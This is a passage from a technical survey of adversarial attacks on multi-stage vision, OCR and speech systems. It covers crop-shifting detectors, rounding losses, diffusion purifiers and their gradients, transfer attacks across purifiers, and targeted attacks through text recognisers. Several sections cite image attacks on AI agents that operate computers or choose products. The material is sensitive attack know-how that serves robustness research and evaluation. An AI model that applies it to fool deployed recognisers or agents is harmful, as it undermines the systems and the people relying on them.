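where C′(s)x is how fast the cropped picture changes as the crop slides, and ∇s lists how strongly each pixel moves the crop. The gradient for the attack is therefore

Jᵀv = C(s)ᵀv + (v · C′(s)x)∇s

An attack with a fixed crop uses only C(s)ᵀv. The other part is the effect of each pixel on the loss through the detector.

This formula covers very small changes. If a perturbation δ moves the crop by Δs, the exact change in the classifier's input is

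C(s + Δs)δ + (C(s + Δs) − C(s))x

The first term is the perturbation, sampled at positions the attacker didn't plan for. The second is the movement of the face within the crop, which can help the attacker by confusing the recogniser on its own. If the box only slid sideways, an overlap of 0.94 would mean a shift of about 3% of its width, or 3.5 pixels in a crop 112 pixels wide. A fine pattern can lose its effect after a much smaller shift.

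The two terms explain why studies disagree about whether a moving crop helps the attack. Croft and colleagues optimised their perturbations on the detected crop, so a shift misaligned them and weakened the attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues built their perturbations for the whole photograph, and these had already lost their original alignment, so a shift mostly harmed the recogniser. The perturbations moved the detector's landmarks by an average of 2.56 pixels, which raised the attack's success by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

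A detector can also respond in jumps that do not show up in any gradient. Suppose the four-pixel system shifts its windows by one pixel whenever the fourth pixel is more than 0.1 brighter than the first. The original attack needs ε above 0.05 to flip the label. But it raises the fourth pixel and lowers the first, so when ε exceeds 0.05, the difference exceeds 0.1, the windows shift, and the score returns to 0.15. The attack therefore fails at every ε.

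An attacker who knows about the jump can avoid it while giving up little. With ε = 0.055, the picture (0.445, 0.445, 0.555, 0.54) keeps the difference at 0.095, so the windows stay in place and the score is −0.0075. To find such a picture, the attacker must run the real detector on the perturbed picture during the attack and reject steps that trigger a shift.

To prepare for small movements, Parlayıcı and colleagues instead add random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels to the landmark positions at every step and differentiate only the crop. Their perturbations, built with MTCNN's landmarks, also worked with RetinaFace, although the two detectors' landmarks differed by 3.24 pixels on average. The system's alignment step, which Croft and colleagues left out, moves every face to the same template and probably removes much of this difference.

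### Perturbations that vanish when the attacker saves the file

Rounding can remove a perturbation before the first stage runs. Attack software usually treats pixel values as continuous, while an image file stores whole numbers. In the four-pixel system on a scale from 0 to 255, the score is 2y₁ − y₂ − 89.25. If every pixel is 90, the score is 0.75. Changing the picture to (89.7, 89.7, 90.3, 90.3) lowers the score to −0.15, but saving the file rounds every pixel back to 90.

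In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner described this problem and expected rounding to weaken an adversarial example only slightly. When the weakening mattered, they repaired the example by changing one pixel value at a time. They noted that rounding rarely affects attacks with large steps, but that they could not ignore it because their own attack made such small changes.

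In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2019) compared the success rates of 20 public attack and verification tools, run with default settings, before and after rounding. Rounding lowered the success rates of 14 tools, and eight of these rates fell by more than half. On ImageNet pictures, Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 100% to 10%, and DeepFool, which looks for a short route to the decision boundary, fell from 100% to 23%. The Basic Iterative Method, which takes gradient steps in whole pixel levels, stayed at 100%. The tools attacked different models, so these figures don't rank them fairly.

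Attacks that minimise the L2 size are vulnerable to rounding for two reasons. First, they spread the perturbation over many pixels, so each change can be tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of L2 length 0.5 spread evenly over a 299 × 299 colour picture changes each value by only about a quarter of an 8-bit level, and rounding removes all of it. Second, they stop close to the decision boundary, and *Walking on the Edge* (2019) observes that rounding can push such a picture back into its true class.

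Duan and colleagues' tests of another attack library support the second explanation. That library's version of the Basic Iterative Method ends with a search for the boundary between the original and attacked pictures. The share of successful attacks lost to rounding rose from 0% to 90% when this search was switched on.

Under an L∞ budget, the simplest fix is to make both the step size and the budget whole multiples of 1/255. When Duan and colleagues changed one attack's step from 0.3 to 76/255, its small loss from rounding disappeared. For nine other attacks, they tried fixed step sizes, larger perturbations or a higher confidence in the wrong label. These changes helped only three of the attacks, and made the perturbations more visible or the attacks slower.

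An attacker can also choose which way to round each value. *DMS* (2024) rounds each value in the direction the gradient favours, and *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) searches among the whole numbers around each value. In the example above, rounding only the first pixel down gives (89, 90, 90, 90), which scores −0.25. This changes one pixel by a full level, so it would exceed an L∞ budget of 0.3 levels, but a file can't store any smaller change.

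A test should measure an attack's success on the saved file. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which attacks AI agents that operate computers, saves its images as 8-bit PNG files before scoring them. JPEG compression at quality 75 still lowered the attack's success rate to 22.6%. Optimising for the compression raised it to 41.3%.

### Errors that the attack didn't cause

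A transformation can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In the four-pixel system, the unperturbed picture (0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.4. If the windows shift by one pixel, its score drops to −0.05 and the label flips. This error occurs without an attack, but a test that counts every wrong label would attribute it to the attacker.

These false successes can be common. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) applied 14 kinds of preprocessing to unperturbed pictures and found that they lowered one classifier's accuracy by an average of 24.1 percentage points. Resizing to half size lowered it by 26.6 points, and a median filter lowered it by 44.8. In face recognition, *ARoFace* (2024) reports that even mild alignment errors can cause failures on low-quality photographs.

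To exclude these errors, a test should count only pictures that the whole system labels correctly without a perturbation:

success rate = share with f(t(x + δ)) ≠ c, among pictures with f(t(x)) = c

If the first stage is random, both runs should use the same random choices where possible. The transformation itself may cause the error, so checking the label on the untransformed picture isn't enough.

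*MissClick* (2026), which attacks models that locate buttons on a screen, reports both accuracy on unperturbed pictures and the attack's success rate. JPEG compression alone reduced one model's accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25%, so the model got at least 5.9% of its previously correct cases wrong. The attack's success rate under the same compression was just under 21%. If that rate is calculated over all the cases the model got right before compression, more than a quarter of the successes could be errors that compression alone would have caused.

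Counting only a particular wrong label as a success also removes most false successes. In Athalye and colleagues' two-dimensional test, the classifier labelled only 70.0% of the transformed but unperturbed images correctly, so if any error had counted, an attacker who did nothing would have had a 30% success rate. The classifier gave the randomly chosen target label to 0.01% of these images, so the transformations alone account for almost none of the reported 96.4% success rate for that label.

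Face recognition has a further source of false results, because a threshold determines whether two photographs match. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced four thresholds used by ten of the thirteen methods they surveyed. The thresholds were meant to accept 1% of pairs of different people as matches. The actual rate was close to 1% on aligned crops, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. These extra matches make impersonating someone look easier, and avoiding a match look harder, than they really are. With thresholds recalculated for whole photographs, the success rate of one published impersonation method fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

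Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector. LowKey perturbations built with Centerface left an average similarity of 0.71 with OpenCV and 0.74 with MediaPipe, but success rates were 22% and 84%. Judged by average similarity, the perturbation was slightly less effective with MediaPipe, so the large difference in success must come from the thresholds or the spread of the scores. Croft and colleagues don't report how often unperturbed photographs fail to match, so some of the 84% may be photographs that would not have matched even without an attack.

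## First stages that redraw the image at random

Averaging over shifts, crops and resizes works because each one keeps most of the picture. A diffusion purifier keeps much less and returns a different picture each time it runs on the same file, so an attacker who can only query it gets a noisy measurement every time. Even researchers with full access have often used poor gradients, which made purifiers look stronger than they were.

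### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from pictures a little at a time. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used one to build a purifier called DiffPure. Many later purifiers follow the same steps:

1. Scale the picture x down slightly and add fresh Gaussian noise ε, which gives √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. The higher the noise level, the closer a is to zero.
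2. Run the diffusion model repeatedly, removing some noise each time, until a clean picture remains. Some versions add a little new noise between these runs.
3. Pass the clean picture to the second model.

Suppose a = 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 57 levels out of 255, while a perturbation of 4 levels shrinks to 3.6, so the noise is much larger than the perturbation at any single pixel. But if the perturbation moves all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 3.6 levels, its total size is about 24 times the standard deviation of the noise along the perturbation's direction. The attacker's pattern is therefore still present when the model starts to redraw the image, and some patterns can influence the result.

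Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data that cluster around 1 and −1. After enough noise, a point that started near 1 can come back near −1, just as a picture of one object would come back as a picture of another.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for an AI agent that chooses one of five products on a shop page. The attacker changed the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 without knowing about the purifier. The noise level is a fraction of the diffusion model's full range.

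| Noise level | Accuracy lost with no attack (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7 |

Estimating the right noise level for each picture didn't help. SSNI, a purifier that does this, kept 56.7% accuracy under attack, while a fixed level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimator did not distinguish the attack's coarse patterns from ordinary content, so SSNI added too little noise.

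### Why a single run reveals so little

When an attacker perturbs the input and runs the purifier again, both the perturbation and the new noise change the output, and the noise can easily have the larger effect. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) plots 400 outputs of DiffPure for clean and attacked pictures. The clean and attacked originals nearly coincide, while the purified versions spread over a far wider area. The paper's perturbations protect photographs from misuse by image generators instead of fooling classifiers, but the purifier is the same.

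The spread determines how many runs a gradient estimate needs. The attacker perturbs x in a random direction, runs the purifier once, and computes the loss on their own copy of the second model. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss between runs on the same picture, and D the typical change in the average loss that one probe causes. If the attacker has already averaged enough runs on x to get a reliable baseline, then k directions give

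relative squared error ≈ (d/k)(1 + s²/D²)

where d is the number of input values. Without noise, the error was about d/k. If s is ten times D, the attacker needs 101 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

For a fixed number of runs N, repeating each probe doesn't reduce the total error. With m repeats per direction, the error is (d/N)(m + s²/D²), which is smallest at m = 1, so the attacker should use every run on a new direction. A larger probe does reduce the error, because it raises D, until curvature makes the slope estimate inaccurate.

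For a 224 × 224 colour picture, an estimate from 1,000 noiseless directions had a cosine of 0.08 with the true gradient. With s = 10D, reaching the same cosine takes 101,000 runs. Nguyen and colleagues timed DiffPure at 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture on one H100 graphics card, so a single gradient estimate would take almost five days. Their own purifier takes 1.08 seconds, which makes it more practical to deploy but faster to attack. An attacker who can fix the purifier's random numbers avoids much of this computation, but a remote service is unlikely to allow that.

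An imitation model trained on pixel error tends to produce a blurred average of the first stage's possible outputs, as it does with compressors that invent texture. The second model never receives that average, and the gradient v at that average can differ from the gradients at the real outputs. A useful copy would also have to reproduce the spread of outputs, so it would have to be a generative model itself.

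### How robustness claims fell

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) compares several attacks on a DiffPure-style purifier for CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Except for DiffPure's original figure, the accuracies below come from the paper's own checks, which average the classifier's outputs over 50 fresh runs.

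| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | none | 86.08 |
| DiffPure's original test, 2022 | approximate | 70.64 |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | approximate | 61.57 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | through a shorter denoising process | 50.59 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | 42.75 |

Lee and Kim's result isn't fully comparable, because the purifier in that test had 87.06% accuracy without an attack instead of 93.33%. Even so, accuracy under attack with exact gradients was about 28 percentage points lower than in DiffPure's original test, a drop of roughly two-fifths.

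DiffHammer (2024) replaced the plain average over the attack's random runs with a loss based on expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for problems with hidden variables. DiffBreak (2025) changed the perturbation. It uses coarse patterns and limits how different the picture looks, as measured by a neural network, rather than how much each pixel changes. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found that DiffBreak reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy in three trials on 64 pictures. DiffBreak doesn't follow the L∞ budget, so this result doesn't mean that DiffPure has no robustness at 8/255.

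All these attacks except the identity attack take gradients through the purifier or a close version of it. They therefore show how weak the purifier is, but an attacker who can only query it can't use them directly.

### Exact gradients, enough steps and fresh noise

The main obstacle to exact gradients was memory. Backpropagation normally stores every intermediate calculation, and a purifier may run a large network 100 times. Du and colleagues save only the picture and the noise at each denoising step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time and applying the chain rule. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps memory use on the graphics card constant.

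The improvement was even larger for a purifier that takes 1,500 steps guided by an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible a picture is. Accuracy was 49.80% under the identity attack and 6.08% under the attack with exact gradients. The researchers had retrained this purifier with a smoother activation function to get useful gradients, so the 6.08% figure applies to their version, not the published one.

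Software defaults can also remove part of the gradient by accident. Some purifiers improve the picture by gradient descent on a score G, repeating

z ← z − η∇G(z)

where η is the step size. The Jacobian of one step is I − ηH, where H is the table of second derivatives of G. By default, PyTorch treats ∇G(z) as a constant when code computes it inside such a loop, which drops H and leaves only I. The attacker believes they are using exact gradients but is really using the identity. Wesego and Rooshenas corrected this mistake in tests of two versions of a purifier called CLIPure. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for one and from 88.0% to 0.0% for the other.

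Their own purifier, TARO, moves the picture towards denoised versions at several noise levels. It kept 88.27% accuracy under an attack that approximated the purification loop with a single step. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with gradients through the whole loop, it kept 71.09% on 128 pictures. Sampling error is too small to explain the 17-point drop, but the two attacks differ in more than how they handle the loop. A version that also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations had similar accuracy under both attacks, at 86.91% and 87.50% respectively.

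Random defences also make it easy to credit an attack with successes it didn't cause. Suppose the purifier's noise gives the score in the four-pixel system a standard deviation of 0.1. The unperturbed picture scores 0.15 on average, so it gets the wrong label on 6.7% of runs. An attack that never changes a pixel will still report success 99.9% of the time if it checks the label after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error.

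Du and colleagues therefore save the final picture and test it on fresh runs. DiffAttack's developers had reported that their attack left 46.88% accuracy. In the new test, on a sample of 510 pictures, accuracy was 55.49% with one fresh run per picture and 61.57% with 50. Results also varied more with single runs. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run per picture and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

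The test should combine runs the way the deployed system does, because the method of combining them affects accuracy even without an attack. On questions about text in photographs, Lin and colleagues found that one purifier lowered the agent's score by 10.8 points when they averaged over four runs, but by only 4.0 when they took a vote over 20 runs.

They also tested attackers who know the defence and have exact gradients through its denoising steps. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked shop pages. Divide-and-Conquer is a purifier that adds more noise inside a region it selects, and its stronger version also adds more noise outside that region.

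| Defence | Attacker unaware of it (%) | Attacker aware of it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |

Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' figures in the last column as upper limits on robustness, and their checks support this. They extended one form of the attack from 60 steps to 180 on 20 pages and added a restart. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, though with Divide-and-Conquer it fell by only 2.5 points. Scoring the attacked pages on 32 fresh runs changed the main results by at most 2.6 points, so a lucky draw of noise doesn't explain those results.

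The check for gradient masking is less reassuring. A larger perturbation budget should make the attack more successful, but Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy was 70.0% at 8/255, 70.0% at 16/255 and 75.0% at 24/255. It fell to 30.0% only at 128/255. This could be a sign of masking, but the test used ten pages, so it could also be chance.

Purifiers whose strength depends on the input need a further test. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, purify a recording lightly and apply stronger purification only if the detector's score shifts past a threshold. They report that the defence also holds against an attacker who knows about it, though their main tests assume one who doesn't. The gradient doesn't capture the jump at the threshold, just as it doesn't when a face detector moves its crop, so a thorough test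 should also search for inputs that stay just below the threshold.

### One public purifier in place of eight

An attacker who lacks the purifier's gradients can compute gradients through a different purifier instead. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested this with a public purifier based on DDIM, a method that removes noise in fewer, larger steps, in this case three. They ran 40 steps of PGD through this purifier and a ResNet-50 classifier, averaging the loss over five runs at each step. They then sent the resulting images to eight other purifiers, each followed by the same ResNet-50. The attack used no gradients from these eight purifiers and no queries to them.

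The test used 500 images and a budget of 4/255. The table gives the percentage that each system mislabelled. The identity attack ran the DDIM purifier forwards but ignored it when computing gradients. The last column gives the results when a simple averaging filter replaced DDIM as the stand-in.

| Target | No attack | Classifier alone | Identity | DDIM stand-in | Averaging-filter stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
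| Averaging filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4 | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

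Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.4%, but this includes the classifier with no purifier, where the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers and 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers. A system that chose one of the eight at random for each picture would still fail 79.5% of the time, so switching between these purifiers would provide little protection.

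The paper says that every system classified all 500 pictures correctly before the attack, but the first column shows errors at that stage. Fresh noise can't explain the errors with the averaging filter or JPEG, which always give the same output for the same picture. The errors don't change the main result, because even if all of DiffPure's 4.8% counted as false successes, the attack would still have fooled about 62% of the pictures the system had labelled correctly.

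A harder test supports the same conclusion. The attack had to produce a particular wrong label, which general damage to the picture would rarely do. With a budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 66.0% of pictures with DiffPure and on an average of 80.9% across the eight purifiers.

Averaging over several runs mattered more than copying the full denoising process. Against DiffPure at 4/255, the attack's success rate rose from 49.0% with one run per attack step to 63.6% with five and 67.4% with ten. Going from five runs to ten raised the time per image from 2.3 to 21.4 minutes, because ten runs didn't fit in memory together. With five runs, using one denoising step instead of three lowered the success rate only to 57.6%, and using five steps raised it only to 64.0%.

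### Maps of what each purifier leaves behind

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture each purifier leaves open to attack. Their method needs only forward runs, so a query-only attacker could use it too:

1. Run the purifier ten times on the picture and average the outputs to get a baseline.
2. Add a random pattern that moves every value up or down by 16/255, and average ten runs again. Do this for five patterns.
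3. Subtract the baseline from each of the five averages to get the response at every value.
4. Mark a value 0 if no response exceeds 2/255. Mark it −1 if all five exceed 2/255 in the same direction, even though the patterns moved the input both ways. Mark everything else +1, meaning that the attacker can still use it.

This takes 60 runs per picture, or about four minutes at DiffPure's speed. The researchers computed the cosine between each pair of purifiers' maps, and all were positive. They conclude that the purifiers leave overlapping regions open to attack, which would explain why one perturbation works on many purifiers.

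But two unrelated maps can have a high cosine. If each map has +1 at a random 80% of values, chosen independently, and 0 elsewhere, their cosine is about 0.8, because most values are +1 in both.

Random noise can also create the −1 marks. If a purifier ignores the perturbation and its outputs vary by much more than 2/255, the baseline and the five other averages are six independent samples from the same distribution. One time in three, the baseline is the highest or lowest of the six, so all five responses point the same way. After allowing for patterns that happen to move the input in only one direction, the method would mark about 31% of values −1 and nearly all the rest +1. Running the same procedure without adding any patterns would show how much of a map is noise.

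Wang and colleagues also plotted how much each purifier changes an unattacked picture. The filters and JPEG left it nearly the same, while the diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. Wang and colleagues argue that these changes are why the identity gradient fails on diffusion purifiers. The low success rates on DiffPure and ContrastDiff fit this explanation, but the identity attack succeeded 64.0% of the time on SSNI, more often than on JPEG.

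The size of the change to a clean picture is an indirect measure of the error in the identity gradient, since darkening every pixel equally would change the picture a lot without making that gradient wrong. Their identity attack also never ran the target purifiers, so it may have failed in some cases because its images didn't transfer to them. Du and colleagues provide better evidence, because both of their attacks used the same purifier, and the one with the identity gradient left about twice as much accuracy as the one with the exact gradient.

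### Limits of the transfer result

All eight systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had its gradients. Wang and colleagues used one classifier to isolate the effect of the purifiers. They point out that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since the averaging filter was a poor substitute for most diffusion purifiers. But transfer may still depend on the shared classifier. In a separate test without purifiers, PGD perturbations built on a ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers only 2.8% of the time at the same perturbation budget. An attacker who doesn't know the classifier behind the purifier should therefore expect a success rate much lower than 79.5%.

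Wang and colleagues argue that strong purifiers make better stand-ins because they leave fewer patterns for the attack to use, and the patterns that remain tend to survive other purifiers. The JPEG results support this, since DDIM was a much better stand-in for JPEG than the averaging filter was. For the diffusion targets, however, DDIM was also the only stand-in of the same kind, so its advantage may come from similarity as well as strength. Wang and colleagues don't say whether any of these targets used the same pretrained diffusion model as the stand-in, which would make them even more similar.

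An attack that breaks one diffusion purifier can fail against another. Wesego and Rooshenas built DiffBreak-style images that reduced their version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy, then tested them on the version of TARO with a learned model of perturbations. This version used the same diffusion model as DiffPure but kept 94.7% accuracy. The test was small and used a different kind of perturbation, but it suggests that purifiers that optimise the image may not share DiffPure's weaknesses.

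An attacker who can query the target can check whether a stand-in purifier works, which Wang and colleagues' attacker could not do. The attacker can build pictures using several public purifiers, send each picture to the real purifier repeatedly, and keep the one with the highest average loss. With fifty runs, the attacker can estimate a picture's success rate with a standard error of at most seven percentage points, which takes about three and a half minutes at DiffPure's speed. The attacker should test the chosen picture on new runs, because the highest of several noisy averages is often partly due to luck.

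## First stages that output text or program features

The first stages discussed so far usually turn one picture into another. A text recogniser instead turns a picture into a string of characters, and a speech recogniser turns a recording into one. In a program classifier, the first stage turns a program into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests. The second model then classifies the string or list.

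Text and program features change in jumps. Most small changes to a picture of a word leave the recognised word the same, but a slightly larger change can swap it for another, so the first stage's Jacobian is useless to an attacker. Rounding also changes in jumps, but its levels are ordered, so an attacker can approximate it with a continuous function. Words have no such order, and Song and Shmatikov (2018) point out in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* that two almost identical pictures can contain words with unrelated meanings. The attacker can't replace the Jacobian with the identity either, because a string doesn't have the same form as a picture.

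Many recognisers compute smooth scores for each possible character before they output text. An attacker who can read those scores can use them to estimate a gradient, which isn't possible from the final text alone.

### Choosing a target and searching for it

As in pre-image recovery for continuous first stages, the attacker can choose a target output and then look for an input that produces it.

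The second model's gradient helps with the choice. Language classifiers often represent each word w by a list of numbers e(w), called an embedding. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the text. Replacing w with w′ changes the loss by about

v · (e(w′) − e(w))

One backward pass gives v at every position, which is enough to rank every possible replacement. The ranking is rough because swapping a word is a large step, so the attacker should test the best candidates on their own copy of the second model. If the classifier adds up a weight for each word, the formula is exact. None of this requires queries to the first stage.

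The search is harder because checking only whether the output equals the target gives the attacker no guidance until an input succeeds. The attacker can instead score outputs by their similarity to the target text, or start from an input that already produces the target and move it towards the original input.

Suppose a scanned review reads "the best hotel". The classifier gives "best" a weight of 1.2, "hotel" 0.1 and "the" 0, and calls a review positive if the total is above 0. This review scores 1.3. The attacker considers three replacements for "best":

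| Replacement | Weight | New total |
|---|---|---|
| worst | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| pest | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| test | 0 | 0.1 |

The gradient points to "worst", but no number of queries will make this recogniser output a five-letter word for this part of the picture. It counts letters by looking for the gaps between them, and no change within the budget of 0.08 can add a letter. "Test" would leave the review positive, so the attacker tries "pest".

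The recogniser reads the first letter as "b" if the area above its round part is darker than the area below, and as "p" otherwise. In this faint scan, the darkness is 0.30 above and 0.18 below. Lightening the upper area and darkening the lower one by ε each narrows the gap by 2ε, so the output stays "best" until ε reaches 0.06. A probe of 0.02 doesn't change the output, so it gives a slope of zero. At 0.08, the recogniser outputs "pest" and the review becomes negative.

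The attacker could also work in the opposite order, by perturbing the picture in many ways, recording each text the first stage returns, and scoring it on the second model. This avoids wasting effort on target texts that the first stage can't be made to produce, but it finds only texts produced by the perturbations the attacker tries.

### Text recognition before a language classifier

Song and Shmatikov attacked systems in which Tesseract, a popular open-source text recogniser, passes its output to language classifiers. They had full access to Tesseract and used its gradients to reach their targets, so their results show what an attacker can do with more than query access.

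The attack tested word replacements on the classifier without using its gradient. For each word in a film review, it tried every vocabulary word within two character edits and kept the one that lowered the classifier's score most. It then made these replacements, most damaging first, until the classifier misclassified the review.

The researchers had to replace about 30% of the words in Rotten Tomatoes reviews to push the score for the correct label below 0.1. For IMDB reviews, which they tested on a different classifier, replacing 1% to 2% pushed it below 0.01. They then made adversarial pictures of 250 reviews from each collection. Tesseract produced the target text with 92% accuracy for Rotten Tomatoes and 88.7% for IMDB, and the classifiers' accuracy fell from 100% to 5% and 0%, respectively. The researchers had picked reviews for which the word replacements already worked, so these figures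 measure only how well they could reach a target. The IMDB result also shows that the classifier can still be fooled when the output doesn't match the target exactly.

The attack succeeded more easily when the target word was spelled like the original. In a separate test on 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend", the success rate ranged from 79% to 97% across 16 fonts. A larger perturbation doesn't always help, because Tesseract returns nothing if a picture is too noisy. Tesseract also uses the surrounding text to read each word, so a perturbed word pasted into another document may not be misread as intended. The pictures failed on another recogniser, OCRopus, which first turns every pixel black or white and so removes almost all of the perturbation.

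### Current text recognisers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tested an attacker who sees only the text that DeepSeek-OCR returns for a page. They measured the similarity between two texts a and b as

2M / (|a| + |b|)

where M is the total length of the matching passages and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the texts. Identical texts score 1. This gave them a number to use in random-direction estimates, with probes that had to be large enough to survive JPEG compression.

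The attack had a budget of 8/255 and at most 181 queries per page. It counted as successful if the similarity to the original output fell to 0.05 or less, which happened on none of the nine English pages. On Chinese pages, where the attack aimed for a chosen text, the output didn't change at all. The model failed most severely on a demonstration page outside the main test, where it repeated itself. The output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity fell to 0.057.

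This is weak evidence that the recogniser is robust. Each step estimated the gradient from only four random directions. Sun and colleagues stress that the number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the picture, but with the same number of queries, the estimate is less accurate for a larger picture. For a 640 × 640 colour picture, four directions give a cosine of about 0.002 with the true gradient, even for a smooth loss. The threshold is also much stricter than an attack on a classifier needs, since one changed word can be enough.

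In *AIRRI*, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026) had more success with much larger perturbations. They wanted to stop students from copying assignments into chatbots, so any recognition error counted as a success. The table shows the percentage of characters wrong on the attacked lines of university assignments under ADBA, the strongest of their text-only attacks.

| Budget | EasyOCR | Tesseract | GOT-OCR2 |
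|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 4.36 | 4.65 | 19.79 |
| 16/255 | 4.34 | 4.40 | 19.77 |
| 32/255 | 6.31 | 6.71 | 21.42 |
| 64/255 | 49.83 | 48.55 | 57.93 |

The error rates barely change for budgets up to 16/255, then rise sharply between 32/255 and 64/255. GOT-OCR2 does badly even at the smallest budget, probably because its developers designed it for whole pages and this test used single lines. The attacks often took thousands of queries.

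Garbled characters don't necessarily change the second model's answer. Salaun and colleagues also tried visible stripes, wider spacing and uneven fading instead of adversarial perturbations. EasyOCR then got 56% of characters wrong, but ChatGPT still scored 77.8% on the assignments using that text, down from 94.4% with text from clean pictures. An attacker who wants to change a particular decision may need to control which words are wrong.

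Some tests skip the recogniser. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines models that extract information from recognised documents. In some of its scenarios, it changes the recognised words or their positions but not the picture. This measures how the second model responds to bad text, but doesn't show that any picture would make the recogniser produce that text.

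### Reaching a chosen phrase in speech recognition

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that an attacker with full gradient access could make DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, output any phrase, with a 100% success rate.

In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked the same recogniser without its gradients. For each of 100 recordings, they chose two common words at random as the target. Their genetic algorithm kept a population of perturbed recordings, combined the best ones and added random noise. Once the output was within two character edits of the target, the attack switched to estimating gradients. A five-second recording has 80,000 values, so the attack probed only 100 of them at a time.

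After 3,000 rounds, 35% of the recordings produced the exact target, and the outputs were on average 2.3 edits away from it. This attack used DeepSpeech's character scores, which can improve while the text stays the same.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes Occam, an attack that uses only the final transcript. Occam starts with synthesised speech of the target phrase, such as "turn off the light". It then alters this speech to bring it closer to the original recording, keeping a change only if it does so and the transcript still matches the target. A recording has about 100,000 values, so Occam splits them into groups, changes one group at a time, and favours directions that have helped before.

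Occam's starting point guarantees success, since the synthesised phrase already gives the right transcript. It succeeded on all 10 recordings for each of five commercial services, using up to 30,000 queries per recording. Five other transcript-only attacks also succeeded on all 10 for every service, so the useful measure is how much noise remains. Occam's recordings had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14.37 decibels, which corresponds to a perturbation about 19% as strong as the original sound. The best of the other five averaged 8.53 decibels, or about 37%.

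When an attack starts from the target, "unreachable" means that the attacker can't get close enough to the original input while keeping the target output. In the hotel example, an attacker could start from a picture of "worst", and the recogniser would output that word, but they couldn't bring the picture within 0.08 of the original without changing the output.

Neither Taori and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues used a classifier to choose their phrases, so their experiments test only the search for an input. Such searches also need many queries. Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, reduced the number by training a network to predict promising search directions.

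More recent attacks have a looser goal, which is to cause any transcription error:

- Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, vary the sounds inside a text-to-speech model instead of adding noise to a recording. They report a 98% success rate without using gradients.
- Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, attack live speech by having a language model guess the speaker's next words. With a noise generator trained on the recogniser's gradients, they raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2.05% to 35.63% at 20 decibels.
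- *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) builds its recordings on a public recogniser and never runs the target while making them.

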